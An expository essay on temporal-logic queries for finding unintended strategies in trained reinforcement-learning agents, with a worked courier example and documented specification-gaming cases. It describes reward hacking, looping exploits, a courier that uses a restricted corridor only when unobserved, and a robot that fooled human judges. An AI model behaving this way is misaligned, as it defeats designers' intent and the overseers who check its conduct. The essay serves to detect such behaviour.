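# Using temporal-logic queries to find unintended strategies in trained agents

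## Agents, returns and temporal queries

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Engineers have trained agents to play video games, drive simulated cars and plan bridge maintenance. Training produces a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick its next action.

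Engineers mostly judge a policy by its return, the total reward that the agent collects in one run, averaged over many runs. Two policies with the same average return can behave quite differently, and one of them may earn its reward in a way that nobody wanted. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how events unfold over time, offers another way to examine them. It can express statements such as "the agent eventually finishes the race" or "the agent stays out of this room until it has permission". Computer scientists have used it since the 1970s to check programs and hardware. A temporal query tests a trained policy's behaviour against a temporal-logic formula.

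### A courier with two routes

As an example, a delivery robot starts at a depot with one parcel. It can always reach the customer by road, which earns 10. A corridor behind a door is quicker, but the door is open only half of the time. If the door is open, the robot arrives early and earns 20. If it is shut, the robot misses the delivery and earns nothing.

This small world is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of:

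- states: here the depot, the road, the corridor, the shut door, the customer's doorstep and a missed delivery;
- actions: at the depot "take the road" or "try the door", and everywhere else only "go on";
- transition probabilities: the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action;
- rewards: a number for each step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action alone, whatever happened earlier.

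Courier A always takes the road. Courier B always tries the door. The recorded sequence of states and actions in one run is a trace, and courier A can produce only one: depot, road, doorstep. Courier B can produce two. Either it goes from the depot through the corridor to the doorstep, or it goes from the depot to the shut door and misses the delivery. The expected return is the return of each possible trace, weighted by its probability:

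- Courier A: 1 × 10 = 10
- Courier B: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10

Couriers A and B have the same average return. Listing the return from each run would distinguish them, since A's returns are all 10 and B's are either 20 or 0, but the list would still give no information about the corridor.

Once a policy is fixed, no choices are left open, and the environment becomes a system of states and transition probabilities. In *COOL-MC*, a study of a tool for checking trained policies, Gross (2026) calls this system the induced Markov chain. Courier B's chain leads from the depot to the corridor or the shut door, each with probability 0.5. It leaves out the road because B never goes there.

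If a policy picks its actions at random, building the chain takes one more calculation. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, multiply the probability that the policy picks each action by the probability that the action leads to a given state, then add up the products. Suppose courier C tries the door in 30% of runs and otherwise takes the road. It enters the corridor with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Its expected return is still 10, as it is for any mixture of the two routes, so how often a courier tries the door can't be worked out from its expected return.

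Keeping only the most likely action in each state is simpler but can give wrong probabilities. It would turn courier C into courier A and change its 0.15 to 0. In a simplified version of the climbing game Crazy Climber, Gross and Spieker computed a collision probability of 0 with only the most likely actions and 1 with all of them, which is the largest error possible.

### Labels and operators

A temporal formula can refer to a corridor only through atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no labels on states. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) calls labels "the only channel" through which a formula can refer to events inside an MDP. Labels can also depend on actions. For example, *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) defines an atomic proposition as a true-or-false test on a state and an action together.

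Someone has to write these tests. In the driving simulation in *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), for example, a domain expert chose the range of vertical coordinates that counts as "lane 1". The courier's world needs two labels, `restricted` on the corridor and `delivered` on the doorstep. The `restricted` label depends on a judgement about the building that appears nowhere in the rewards, and no formula can refer to it until someone writes it down.

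Temporal operators turn labels into statements about time. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, brought this kind of logic to the checking of software and argued that the prevailing notions of a correct program reduce to two: something holds throughout the run, or one event eventually follows another. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of that work, expresses them with a handful of operators. With ¬ for "not", the four that matter most are:

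- G, always: `G ¬restricted` means that the courier never enters the corridor.
- F, eventually: `F delivered` means that at some step the parcel arrives.
- X, next: `X restricted` means that the courier is in the corridor one step from now.
- U, until: `¬restricted U delivered` means that the parcel arrives and the courier stays out of the corridor up to that point.

The courier's three possible traces give these results:

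| Trace | `G ¬restricted` | `F delivered` | `X restricted` | `¬restricted U delivered` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| depot, road, doorstep | true | true | false | true |
| depot, corridor, doorstep | false | true | true | false |
| depot, shut door, missed | true | false | false | false |

In the last row, the courier is stuck at a shut door but still obeys the ban on the corridor. Only a formula that requires a delivery, such as `F delivered`, shows that the run failed.

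LTL was originally defined for runs that never end, such as those of an operating system. For runs that end, such as a courier's, researchers use LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces. LTLf uses the same symbols, but some meanings change because the trace ends. The last step has no next step, so in Bacchiani's definition any formula that starts with X is false there. `G (X ¬restricted)` is therefore false on every finite trace, including courier A's, even though it looks like a harmless way to ban the corridor from the second step on.

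Formulas for repetition can change meaning when a run is finite. On an endless run, `G F depot` (where `depot` is a label on the depot) means that the courier keeps returning to the depot forever. On a finite trace, it means only that the label holds at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi pointed out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). An engineer who uses it to look for a looping agent will therefore find any agent whose run ends at the depot, whether or not it looped. A better formula is `F (depot ∧ X F (depot ∧ X F depot))`, with ∧ for "and", which is true if the courier is at the depot on at least three separate steps.

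An LTLf formula applies to one trace at a time, while PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) is for queries about a whole Markov chain. PCTL places a temporal formula inside a probability operator. For example, `P=?[F restricted]` is the probability that a run enters the corridor at some point, called the satisfaction probability of `F restricted`. It is 0 for courier A and 0.5 for courier B, although both have an expected return of 10. This query requires a label marking the corridor as restricted. Without that label, the engineer could still have used `P=?[F delivered]` to find that B delivers only half of its parcels, but could not have queried where B goes.

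The probability operator also accepts deadlines. `P=?[F<=1 restricted]` is the probability of entering the corridor within one step, which is again 0.5 for courier B.

### Four uses of a query

An engineer can put the same formula to a policy and want different things back.

**A verdict** is a plain true or false. In ordinary LTL, a system satisfies a formula if all its runs do, so `G ¬restricted` is true of courier A and false of courier B. With probabilities, the verdict depends on a threshold. PRISM is a widely used model checker, a program that checks a temporal formula against all the reachable behaviour of a model, whereas testing covers only a sample. PRISM's manual page *Syntax And Semantics* gives the example `P>0.5[F "error"]`, which is true only if the probability of an error is greater than 0.5. A badly placed threshold can hide the difference the query was meant to find. On the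 corridor, for example, `P>0.5[F restricted]` is false for both couriers, since B's probability is exactly 0.5.

**A probability** avoids that problem, because `P=?` returns the number itself. We can divide the probability that courier B both enters the corridor and delivers by the probability that it delivers. The result is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so every parcel that B delivers has gone through the corridor. A probability can also be compared with what the environment allows. PRISM's *The P operator* explains that an MDP without a fixed policy has no single answer to such a query, only a minimum and a maximum over all policies. For entering the corridor these are 0 and 0.5, so the environment doesn't force a courier inside, and no policy could enter more often than B does.

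**Retrieval** returns the traces themselves. Given a hundred recorded runs of courier B, the query `F restricted` should return about fifty, which a person can then watch. In ASQ-IT, built by Amitai and colleagues, a user fills in drop-down menus, the system turns the choices into an LTLf formula, and the user gets video clips that match it. In one of their test games, a frog crossing a road sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason, and a user could ask for clips in which it did so even though the way ahead was clear. Retrieval requires far less knowledge than computing an exact probability. ASQ-IT needs a simulator to run the agent in, but it doesn't need the transition probabilities or access to the policy's internals.

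**Filling a gap** reverses the procedure. The engineer writes a formula with a gap in it, and an algorithm works out what belongs there. Chan introduced the idea in *Temporal-Logic Queries* (2000) as a way to understand a model as well as check it. In one of his examples, some requests never receive an acknowledgement. The engineer can use the query `AG(? → AF ack)` to find the condition that does guarantee one, where A means "on every path" and the arrow means "implies".

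We can also ask what guarantees a delivery by courier B, since `F delivered` is false on half of its runs. With the two available labels, the most general filling for `G(? → F delivered)` is "`restricted` or `delivered`". Apart from having already delivered the parcel, being in the corridor is the only labelled condition from which B is sure to deliver. The method is attractive because the engineer did not need to suspect the corridor to get this answer. *Temporal Logic Query Checking*, a later paper on the technique, describes its purpose as discovering properties "not known a priori". However, the answer can only use labels that already exist. In *Temporal-Logic Query Checking over Finite Data Streams*, Huang and Cleaveland (2020) extended the approach from models to recorded data, where the filled-in formula has to be true of every log in a given set.

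Chan's own term, "temporal-logic query", covers only this gap-filling kind. The broader term "temporal query" takes in all four.

### Three kinds of unintended strategy

An unintended strategy is a stable pattern of behaviour that the designers did not want and training did not remove. A courier that skids into the corridor once in ten thousand runs has had an accident, whereas courier B's behaviour is stable because it heads for the door every time. Whether B's strategy is unintended depends on what the designers wanted, which neither the MDP nor the formula contains. A probability of 0.5 is harmless if the firm regards the corridor as a legitimate short cut, but if the corridor is off limits, it is a defect that did not show up in the average return.

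In a degenerate strategy, the agent loops or stalls. If the training penalty for missed deliveries is too heavy, a courier may learn never to leave the depot, which `G depot` describes exactly. Describing a courier that drives round the block all day requires a formula that counts visits, together with `G ¬delivered`.

An agent with an evasive strategy avoids the situation that a rule covers. For example, a rule may require that every parcel a courier accepts must arrive: `G(accepted → F delivered)`. A courier that refuses all parcels satisfies this rule on every run (logicians call this vacuity) but delivers nothing. An agent can also evade an observer. If a camera is on in half of the runs, a courier might take the road when the camera is on and try the door when it is off. This courier enters the corridor in a quarter of all runs and still averages 10, but the camera never records it there.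 If the state includes the camera's status, labelled `watched`, two queries reveal the pattern, because `P=?[F(restricted ∧ watched)]` is 0 and `P=?[F(restricted ∧ ¬watched)]` is 0.25.

Reward hacking means gaining reward without achieving the purpose the reward was meant to measure. If the firm pays for each parcel scanned, assuming that couriers scan parcels at the customer's door, a courier can scan its parcel at the depot and throw it away. The formula `F scanned ∧ G ¬delivered` picks out such runs. It needs one label for the event that earns the reward and another for the outcome the firm cares about. In a real system, the outcome label is often harder to define, and if the outcome had been easy to measure, the firm would probably have rewarded it directly.

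These kinds of unintended strategy overlap. A courier that is paid by the mile and circles the block is both looping and hacking its reward. If it circles only when the camera is off, it is also evasive.

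## What a temporal query can show that a return cannot

Couriers A and B have the same expected return because an average discards most of the information about individual runs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loss in value functions, which are expected returns from a given state onwards. Adding the rewards together removes the information about when and where the agent collects them.

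Sometimes a second reward function can measure what the first one missed. If the firm gave one point for each entry into the corridor, courier B's expected return would be 0.5, the same value as `P=?[F restricted]`. For a query this simple, temporal logic is only a convenience. The theoretical argument for using it is that it can describe behaviour that no reward function of the usual kind can pick out.

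### Behaviour that no Markov reward captures

The usual kind is a Markov reward, which depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the expected return of a policy π as a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) × F(s,a)

Here R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s,a) is the expected number of times π does so, with later visits counting less if the designers discount future rewards. Two policies with the same expected counts therefore have the same expected return under every Markov reward.

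Policies with the same expected counts can still behave differently. Suppose that the door is now always open and that couriers make two deliveries a day. Courier D tosses a coin each morning and uses the corridor for both deliveries or for neither, while courier E tosses a coin before each delivery. Each delivery goes through the corridor with probability 0.5, so the expected counts are identical. But `P=?[F restricted]`, the probability of using the corridor at least once that day, is 0.5 for courier D and 0.75 for courier E. The probabilities differ because courier D always makes the same choice for both deliveries, while courier E chooses independently each time. Expected return does not reflect this difference when rewards are assigned to single steps.

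*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The two states are the road and the station. The car can stay on the road or go to the station, and from the station it returns to the road. If the trip to the station is labelled `petrol`, the task is the LTL formula `¬petrol U (petrol ∧ X G ¬petrol)`, which means that the car does not visit the station until some point, then visits it once and never again.

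No Markov reward can make only the successful policies optimal when policies are judged by average reward per step over an endless run. A successful car visits the station once and stays on the road forever after. One visit does not affect an average over infinitely many steps, so the car's average is the reward for staying on the road. A car that stays on the road but never refuels has the same average, so any reward that makes the first car optimal also makes the second optimal, although the second fails the task. The probability of satisfying the formula is 1 for the first car and 0 for the second.

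Discounting doesn't help, because for a discounted sum of Markov rewards there is always an optimal policy without memory. A car without memory chooses with the same probabilities each time it is on the road, so it either never visits the station or keeps returning to it.

Giving the reward a memory does help. The paper uses a reward machine, a reward function with a few internal states, to track whether there have been no visits, one, or more than one. The car receives a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one. The paper proves that, for average rewards, a suitable machine exists for every LTL objective. The obstacle is therefore the missing memory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes a similar point about earlier impossibility results, which concern rewards that are Markov over the environment's original states. An engineer could remove the difficulty by adding a visit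 counter to the state, but anyone who knows to do that already has the temporal property in mind.

The best known of those earlier results are in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of traces, and for each definition they found tasks that no Markov reward captures. In one, an agent on a grid can pick any direction but must always move in that direction. As a formula, this is just `G left ∨ G right ∨ G up ∨ G down`, where ∨ means "or".

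In another of their examples, an agent has two states and two actions, and it must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If a reward makes both optimal, both actions must be equally good in both states. Using the same action everywhere is then optimal too, so the reward fails to rule it out. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition they tried, some sets had no matching reward.

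Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, added attitudes to risk to the list. A firm may prefer courier A's certain 10 to courier B's gamble between 20 and 0. To capture this preference, it could look for a new reward that ranks all traces as before but gives less weight to large totals. Skalse and Abate proved that this is generally impossible with a discount factor of at least 0.5, because a Markov reward that preserves the ranking of all conceivable traces can only shift or rescale the old totals. In a world as small as the courier's, the firm could avoid the problem by cutting the reward for a corridor delivery, but that requires detailed knowledge of the environment. With the query `P>=0.99[F delivered]`, the firm can state its demand for reliability directly.

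Some instructions are about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". For any one known environment, some reward ranks policies correctly by this instruction, but no single reward does so in all environments. LTL can't express the instruction either, because an LTL formula concerns only what happens on a trace. A branching logic such as CTL can, but on the induced Markov chain it covers only the paths that the policy itself might take. To check the instruction, the engineer would have to go back to the MDP, work out which states allow a return, label them `returnable`, and then check `G returnable` on the policy.

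Rewards are still useful for training. Skalse and Abate point out that any single deterministic policy without memory is optimal under some Markov reward. Temporal logic also has gaps. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective and found that LTL, reward machines and long-run average rewards can each express something that the other two can't. An LTL formula is either true or false on a trace, so no single formula can rank a guaranteed return of 20 above a guaranteed 10 and a guaranteed 10 above a guaranteed 0. Replacing the return with a query would lose that information, so it makes more sense to use both.

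### Proxy rewards and partial objectives

A reward can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of this problem. Take two reward functions, a proxy that the designers use in training and a true reward that reflects what they want, with expected returns J₁ and J₂. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

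J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, at least for a robot that makes a fixed choice of rooms. If it rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable:

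| Rooms cleaned | Proxy return | True return | `F kitchen_clean` |
|---|---|---|---|
| bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 | true |
| attic | 1 | 1 | false |

The last column shows how a temporal query fits into the definition. `F kitchen_clean` is a partial statement of the true objective, and its satisfaction probability can stand in for J₂. From the upper row to the lower one, the proxy return rises from 0 to 1 while the satisfaction probability falls from 1 to 0. An engineer who tracked both numbers during training would see them move in opposite directions without having written down the full true reward.

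However, the formula covers only part of the task. A robot that cleans only the kitchen satisfies it but leaves two rooms dirty. Here we could list everything that matters by requiring all three rooms to be cleaned. For most real tasks nobody can write a complete list, so a satisfied query rules out only the failures it describes.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that hackability is almost unavoidable when the set includes all policies, including random ones. A pair of rewards is then unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Each return is the weighted sum above, so when two rewards weight the counts differently, a small change in the policy's probabilities can usually raise one return and lower the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. However, for any finite set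 of policies that differ in their counts, there are less trivial unhackable pairs.

A trained agent does not necessarily hack its reward, because the definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never come near that pair. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. This definition applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. Under either definition, whether a particular agent has hacked its reward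 is an empirical question, and Skalse and colleagues recommend validating policies trained on learned rewards before deployment.

### Comparing runs with and without an observer

Some evasive strategies don't show up in any single run. An example is the earlier courier that uses the corridor only when the camera is off, again assuming the door is always open. One trace shows it on the road with the camera on, and another shows it in the corridor with the camera off. The courier is evasive because its route depends on the camera, which can only be seen by comparing the traces.

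No LTL formula can express that contrast under the usual definition, where a policy satisfies a formula when all its traces do. Suppose a formula were true of every courier that ignores the camera and false of the evasive one. Couriers that always take the road or always take the corridor ignore the camera, so the formula would be true of both road traces and both corridor traces, watched and unwatched. Those are the only four possible traces, and the evasive courier produces two of them, so the formula would be true of the evasive courier too.

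A requirement on a whole set of traces is called a hyperproperty. Hyperproperties come from computer security, where a program may leak a secret although each run looks innocent by itself. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which extends LTL with variables that stand for traces. One of their formulas requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. We can adapt it to the courier, with `heavy` as a label for runs that start with a heavy parcel:

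`∀t ∀t′. (heavy_t ↔ heavy_t′) → G(restricted_t ↔ restricted_t′)`

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ↔ means "exactly when", and the subscript shows which trace a label belongs to. The formula requires that in any two runs with the same kind of parcel, the courier is in the corridor at the same steps. It omits the camera because the camera is not supposed to matter. The evasive courier violates the formula, and its two traces together are the counterexample.

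The condition before the arrow has to include everything that may legitimately change the route. If the door were sometimes shut, courier B would violate this formula even with no camera affecting its route. A courier that picks its route by coin toss would also violate it. For random policies, the right comparison is between probabilities. Clarkson and colleagues left this to future work, and Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour took it up in *HyperPCTL* (2018).

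An engineer can often make that comparison with the earlier pair of queries about the `watched` label, by dividing the first result by the probability that the camera is on and the second by the probability that it is off. This requires some runs with the camera on and some with it off, just as the supervisor is present in only some runs of the supervisor gridworld, a small test environment.

### Exact probabilities and samples

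An engineer can compute a satisfaction probability from a model or estimate it by running the agent and counting. The difference matters most for rare events. Suppose an event has probability p in each run. The chance that it never occurs in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

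If a query finds no unintended behavior in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that the probability of that behavior is below about 3/n per run. A hundred clean runs show only that the probability is below about 3%, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs. The bound also assumes a single query. An engineer who checks twenty queries against the same runs, and wants 95% confidence in all the answers together, has to use about 6/n.

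A small sample of runs can reveal many unintended strategies, because they are stable habits. Courier B enters the corridor in half of its runs, so the probability that ten runs would miss this is about one in a thousand. A policy that reliably does something bad in a rare situation is harder to catch. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that when falsification, a search for runs that violate a formula, finds none, this does not guarantee that none exist.

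Exact computation handles rare events well, because a transition with probability 0.000001 enters the equations like any other. But the result is only as accurate as the model's transition probabilities, which are unknown for many environments. Sampling needs only a simulator or the real system, and the number of runs it requires doesn't depend on the number of states. However, its bound holds only under the conditions tested, so three million runs in summer reveal little about a courier that behaves differently on ice.

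### What an exact answer costs

*Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2018) describes the standard method for checking PCTL on a Markov chain. The algorithm finds the states where each of the smallest parts of the formula is true, then combines the results. For a formula such as `F restricted`, it first marks the states from which the event is certain or impossible, which requires only a search of the chain's transitions. It then solves a system of linear equations for the remaining states.

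As an example, suppose that a courier tries a door that is open half of the time. When the door is shut, the courier tries again with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives up. Let x be the probability that it eventually enters. Then

x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × x

and x = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A larger chain has one such equation for each undecided state.

LTL formulas cost more, because the algorithm has to keep track of which parts of the formula are still unfulfilled. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, worked out how much more:

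| Problem | Growth in time with the model | Growth in time with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| PCTL on a Markov chain | polynomial | linear |
| LTL on a Markov chain: is the probability 1? | linear | exponential |
| LTL on a Markov chain: exact probability | polynomial | exponential |
| LTL on an MDP: is the probability 1 under every policy? | quadratic | doubly exponential |

In the worst case, checking one trained policy therefore takes less computation than checking all possible policies at once. The exponential growth in computation with formula length is also less of a problem because, as Courcoubetis and Yannakakis observe, programs tend to be large and specifications short.

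For LTLf, a common approach is to turn the formula into a deterministic automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace step by step. The automaton for `¬restricted U delivered` needs only three states, for "undecided", "satisfied" and "violated". A checker then pairs each state of the environment with each state of the automaton, which gives at most 18 pairs for the courier's original six states. In the worst case, the automaton is far larger. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) describes a conversion that twice replaces states with sets of states. Since k states have 2ᵏ subsets, a formula of length n can lead to an automaton with roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, or about four billion for n = 5. *DeepDFA* (2026) notes that the automata are often quite small in practice. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) gives the same doubly exponential worst case for LTL on endless runs.

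The size of the environment is usually the bigger problem. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes state explosion, in which the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A warehouse with 40 shelf spaces, each either full or empty, has 2⁴⁰ possible arrangements, about 1.1 trillion, without counting the robots' positions. With that many states, even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can still be too slow. Comparing pairs of traces increases the number further, because a checker that runs two copies of a system side by side has to consider up to the square of the number of states.

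### Strategies that nobody imagined

The main theoretical objection to temporal queries is that they can refer only to labels, so no query can distinguish two traces that have the same labels at every step. A courier might open each parcel on the road, photograph the contents and reseal it before delivering it. If the only labels are `restricted` and `delivered`, no query can distinguish this courier from courier A. Designers choose a finite set of labels in advance, and no such set seems likely to cover every strategy that training might produce.

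In a finite MDP, the vocabulary can be detailed enough that, for any two different traces, some formula separates them. Subramani and colleagues achieve this by treating every transition as its own atomic proposition. Someone still has to think of the formula, and no label can capture something the state leaves out. If the model has no variable for whether a parcel is open, nobody can define a label for it.

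A list of satisfied queries can show only that a policy has none of the unintended strategies the formulas describe, so the policy may still have others. Query checking and formula learning partly address this limitation by letting an algorithm propose the formula, but the algorithm can use only the labels or variables available to it.

A temporal query can catch strategies that nobody has thought of. `F delivered` (the parcel is eventually delivered) is false on every run in which the parcel fails to arrive, whatever the courier did instead. The engineer has to imagine the outcome, but doesn't have to foresee how the agent might bring it about. A formula that states what must happen therefore covers far more unforeseen behaviour than one that bans a particular trick. Queries do depend on labels that somebody chose beforehand, but reward functions depend on pre-chosen features in the same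 way, and neither `F delivered` nor a reward for deliveries detects that the courier opened the parcel. If the engineers keep the full record of each run, and not only its labels, they can add a missing label later and check the old runs again.

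## Surprising behaviours on record, and the queries that would have caught them

Published accounts of trained agents describe many strategies that scored well but that nobody wanted. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind combined several lists of these strategies with readers' submissions in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and many colleagues, collects others from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures. For the best-documented cases, we know enough about the reward and the behaviour to work out which temporal query would have exposed the strategy.

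None of the researchers used temporal logic on these agents. The formulas below are reconstructions written with hindsight, so they are bound to match the known strategies. Comparing what the formulas require is more informative. Some require only a label for success, some depend on the order of events, and some require a fact that the reward leaves out.

### Agents that never reach the goal

Most people think the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progressing round the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that OpenAI assumed the score would reflect finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The trained boat found a lagoon where it circled repeatedly and knocked over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught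 fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. OpenAI describes the boat's behaviour on screen but doesn't mention any statistic that revealed it.

The obvious query is `P=?[F finished]`, which needs one label, true when the boat crosses the finishing line. For a boat that circles in the lagoon until time runs out, the answer is 0. A boat that can't steer would also get 0, but it wouldn't outscore people, so the query is most telling next to the return. A longer formula describes the trick itself:

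`F(target1 ∧ X(¬checkpoint U target1))`

This query matches runs in which the boat hits a particular target twice without passing a checkpoint in between. It needs labels for the target and for the checkpoints along the course.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. In the simplest version, without discounting, a potential-based reward for moving from state s to state s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a fixed function that measures progress. These differences add up to 0 around any closed loop, so the boat would have earned nothing by circling.

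Some Pong agents failed in a similar way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training agents without giving them the game's score. A judge compares pairs of clips one or two seconds long, a neural network learns to predict the judge's preferences, and the agent trains on the predicted reward. In one Pong experiment, the judge was a program and all the comparisons came from the start of training. Some of the resulting agents avoided losing points but didn't score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. `F scored` is false on such a run. Christiano and colleagues didn't need the formula because they had kept the real score for evaluation.

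In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The reward was 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm above the table and 1 for stacking it. While they were designing these rewards, one agent learned to hold the brick and never stack it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. `F grasped ∧ G ¬stacked` describes this behaviour, but checking `F stacked` alone is enough to detect it.

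With the final reward, the return alone would have been enough to show that an arm had stacked the brick. The reward was at most 0.5 per step until the brick was stacked, so an arm that never stacked it could collect no more than 75 over the 150 steps of an episode. Popov and colleagues report that policies with a mean return above 100 stacked reliably. Their final policy succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

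### Agents that profit from the order of events

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player changes the colours of platforms in a pyramid by hopping on them, and a level ends when every platform has the right colour. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on this game, using its score as the reward. They used an evolution strategy, which tried about 800 random variations of a neural network at each step and moved towards the 50 that scored best. The researchers noticed two exploits when they watched the agents play.

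In one of them, the agent collects some points and then loses interest in the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, which brings enough points for an extra life, and the agent repeats the cycle over and over. A count of deaths would look like poor play, and so would a count of completed levels. The following formula links each death to its reward:

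`F(jump_off ∧ (¬coloured U life_gained))`

The formula is true if the agent jumps off and then gains a life before it colours another platform. The labels mark the jump, a platform turning the right colour and the extra life. An agent might do this once by accident, so a query for a habit should nest the formula to require several repetitions.

The other exploit uses a bug in the game. The agent completes the first level and then jumps about, apparently at random. The platforms blink, the second level never starts, and the agent quickly gains close to a million points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. This behaviour violates `G(cleared → F next_level)`, which requires that clearing a level always leads to the next one. The formula tests the game rather than the agent, so an engineer would be more likely to write it when checking the simulator.

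In this case, the scores alone were a reason to look closer. The same network triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 evaluation runs. Its mean score was 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the other two training runs had means of 16,673 and 5,137. A standard deviation that large means that a few runs scored very differently from the rest, and listing the 30 scores would have shown which ones.

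In Road Runner, another Atari game, a bird runs from a coyote and earns points for eating seed and knocking the coyote out. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, describe an exploit that they credit to earlier work by Bellemare and colleagues. By dying at a precise moment, the agent gets to repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more than it could on the harder Level 2. With `post` as a label for some landmark on Level 1, a formula for the replay is:

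`F(post ∧ X(¬level2 U (died ∧ F post)))`

The formula holds when the agent passes the landmark, dies before reaching Level 2 and later passes the landmark again. A clumsy agent would also satisfy it sometimes. To distinguish a learned strategy from clumsiness, an engineer could track how the probability of satisfying the formula changes during training. If it rises together with the return, the agent is gaining reward by dying.

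Saunders and colleagues found a new version of the exploit in a similar way, but with a plain death rate. They had trained a second neural network to block moves that would kill the agent on Level 1. For 16 million frames the agent rarely died, apart from occasional spikes in deaths that came with drops in reward. Then the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without a blocker, about 0.005 per frame. People had to watch videos to find out what the agent was doing. It was running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote, in a position that the blocker presumably failed to recognise.

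### Facts that the reward leaves out

The same preference-learning method produced an agent that fooled its judges. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Human judges compared pairs of clips and chose the one that looked better. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so it appeared to be grasping the object when it held nothing. OpenAI gives no scores and doesn't explain how anyone noticed. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

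We could look for this behaviour with `F(looks_grasped ∧ ¬contact)`, or simply with `F lifted`. The results depend on where the labels come from. If a program computed `lifted` from the same camera image the judges saw, it could make the same mistake, and the query would wrongly indicate a grasp. A simulator can supply `contact` directly because it computes which bodies touch. On a real robot, this label would need a touch sensor or a second camera.

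In a similar failure in the Lego experiments, one agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. If the point is on the underside, for instance, turning the brick upside down raises the point without lifting the brick. The formula `F(grasp_reward ∧ ¬clear)` finds the steps where the agent gets the reward while part of the brick still rests on the table. The `clear` label has to use the brick's lowest point, whichever way up it is, because reusing the reward's height measurement would repeat the error in the query.

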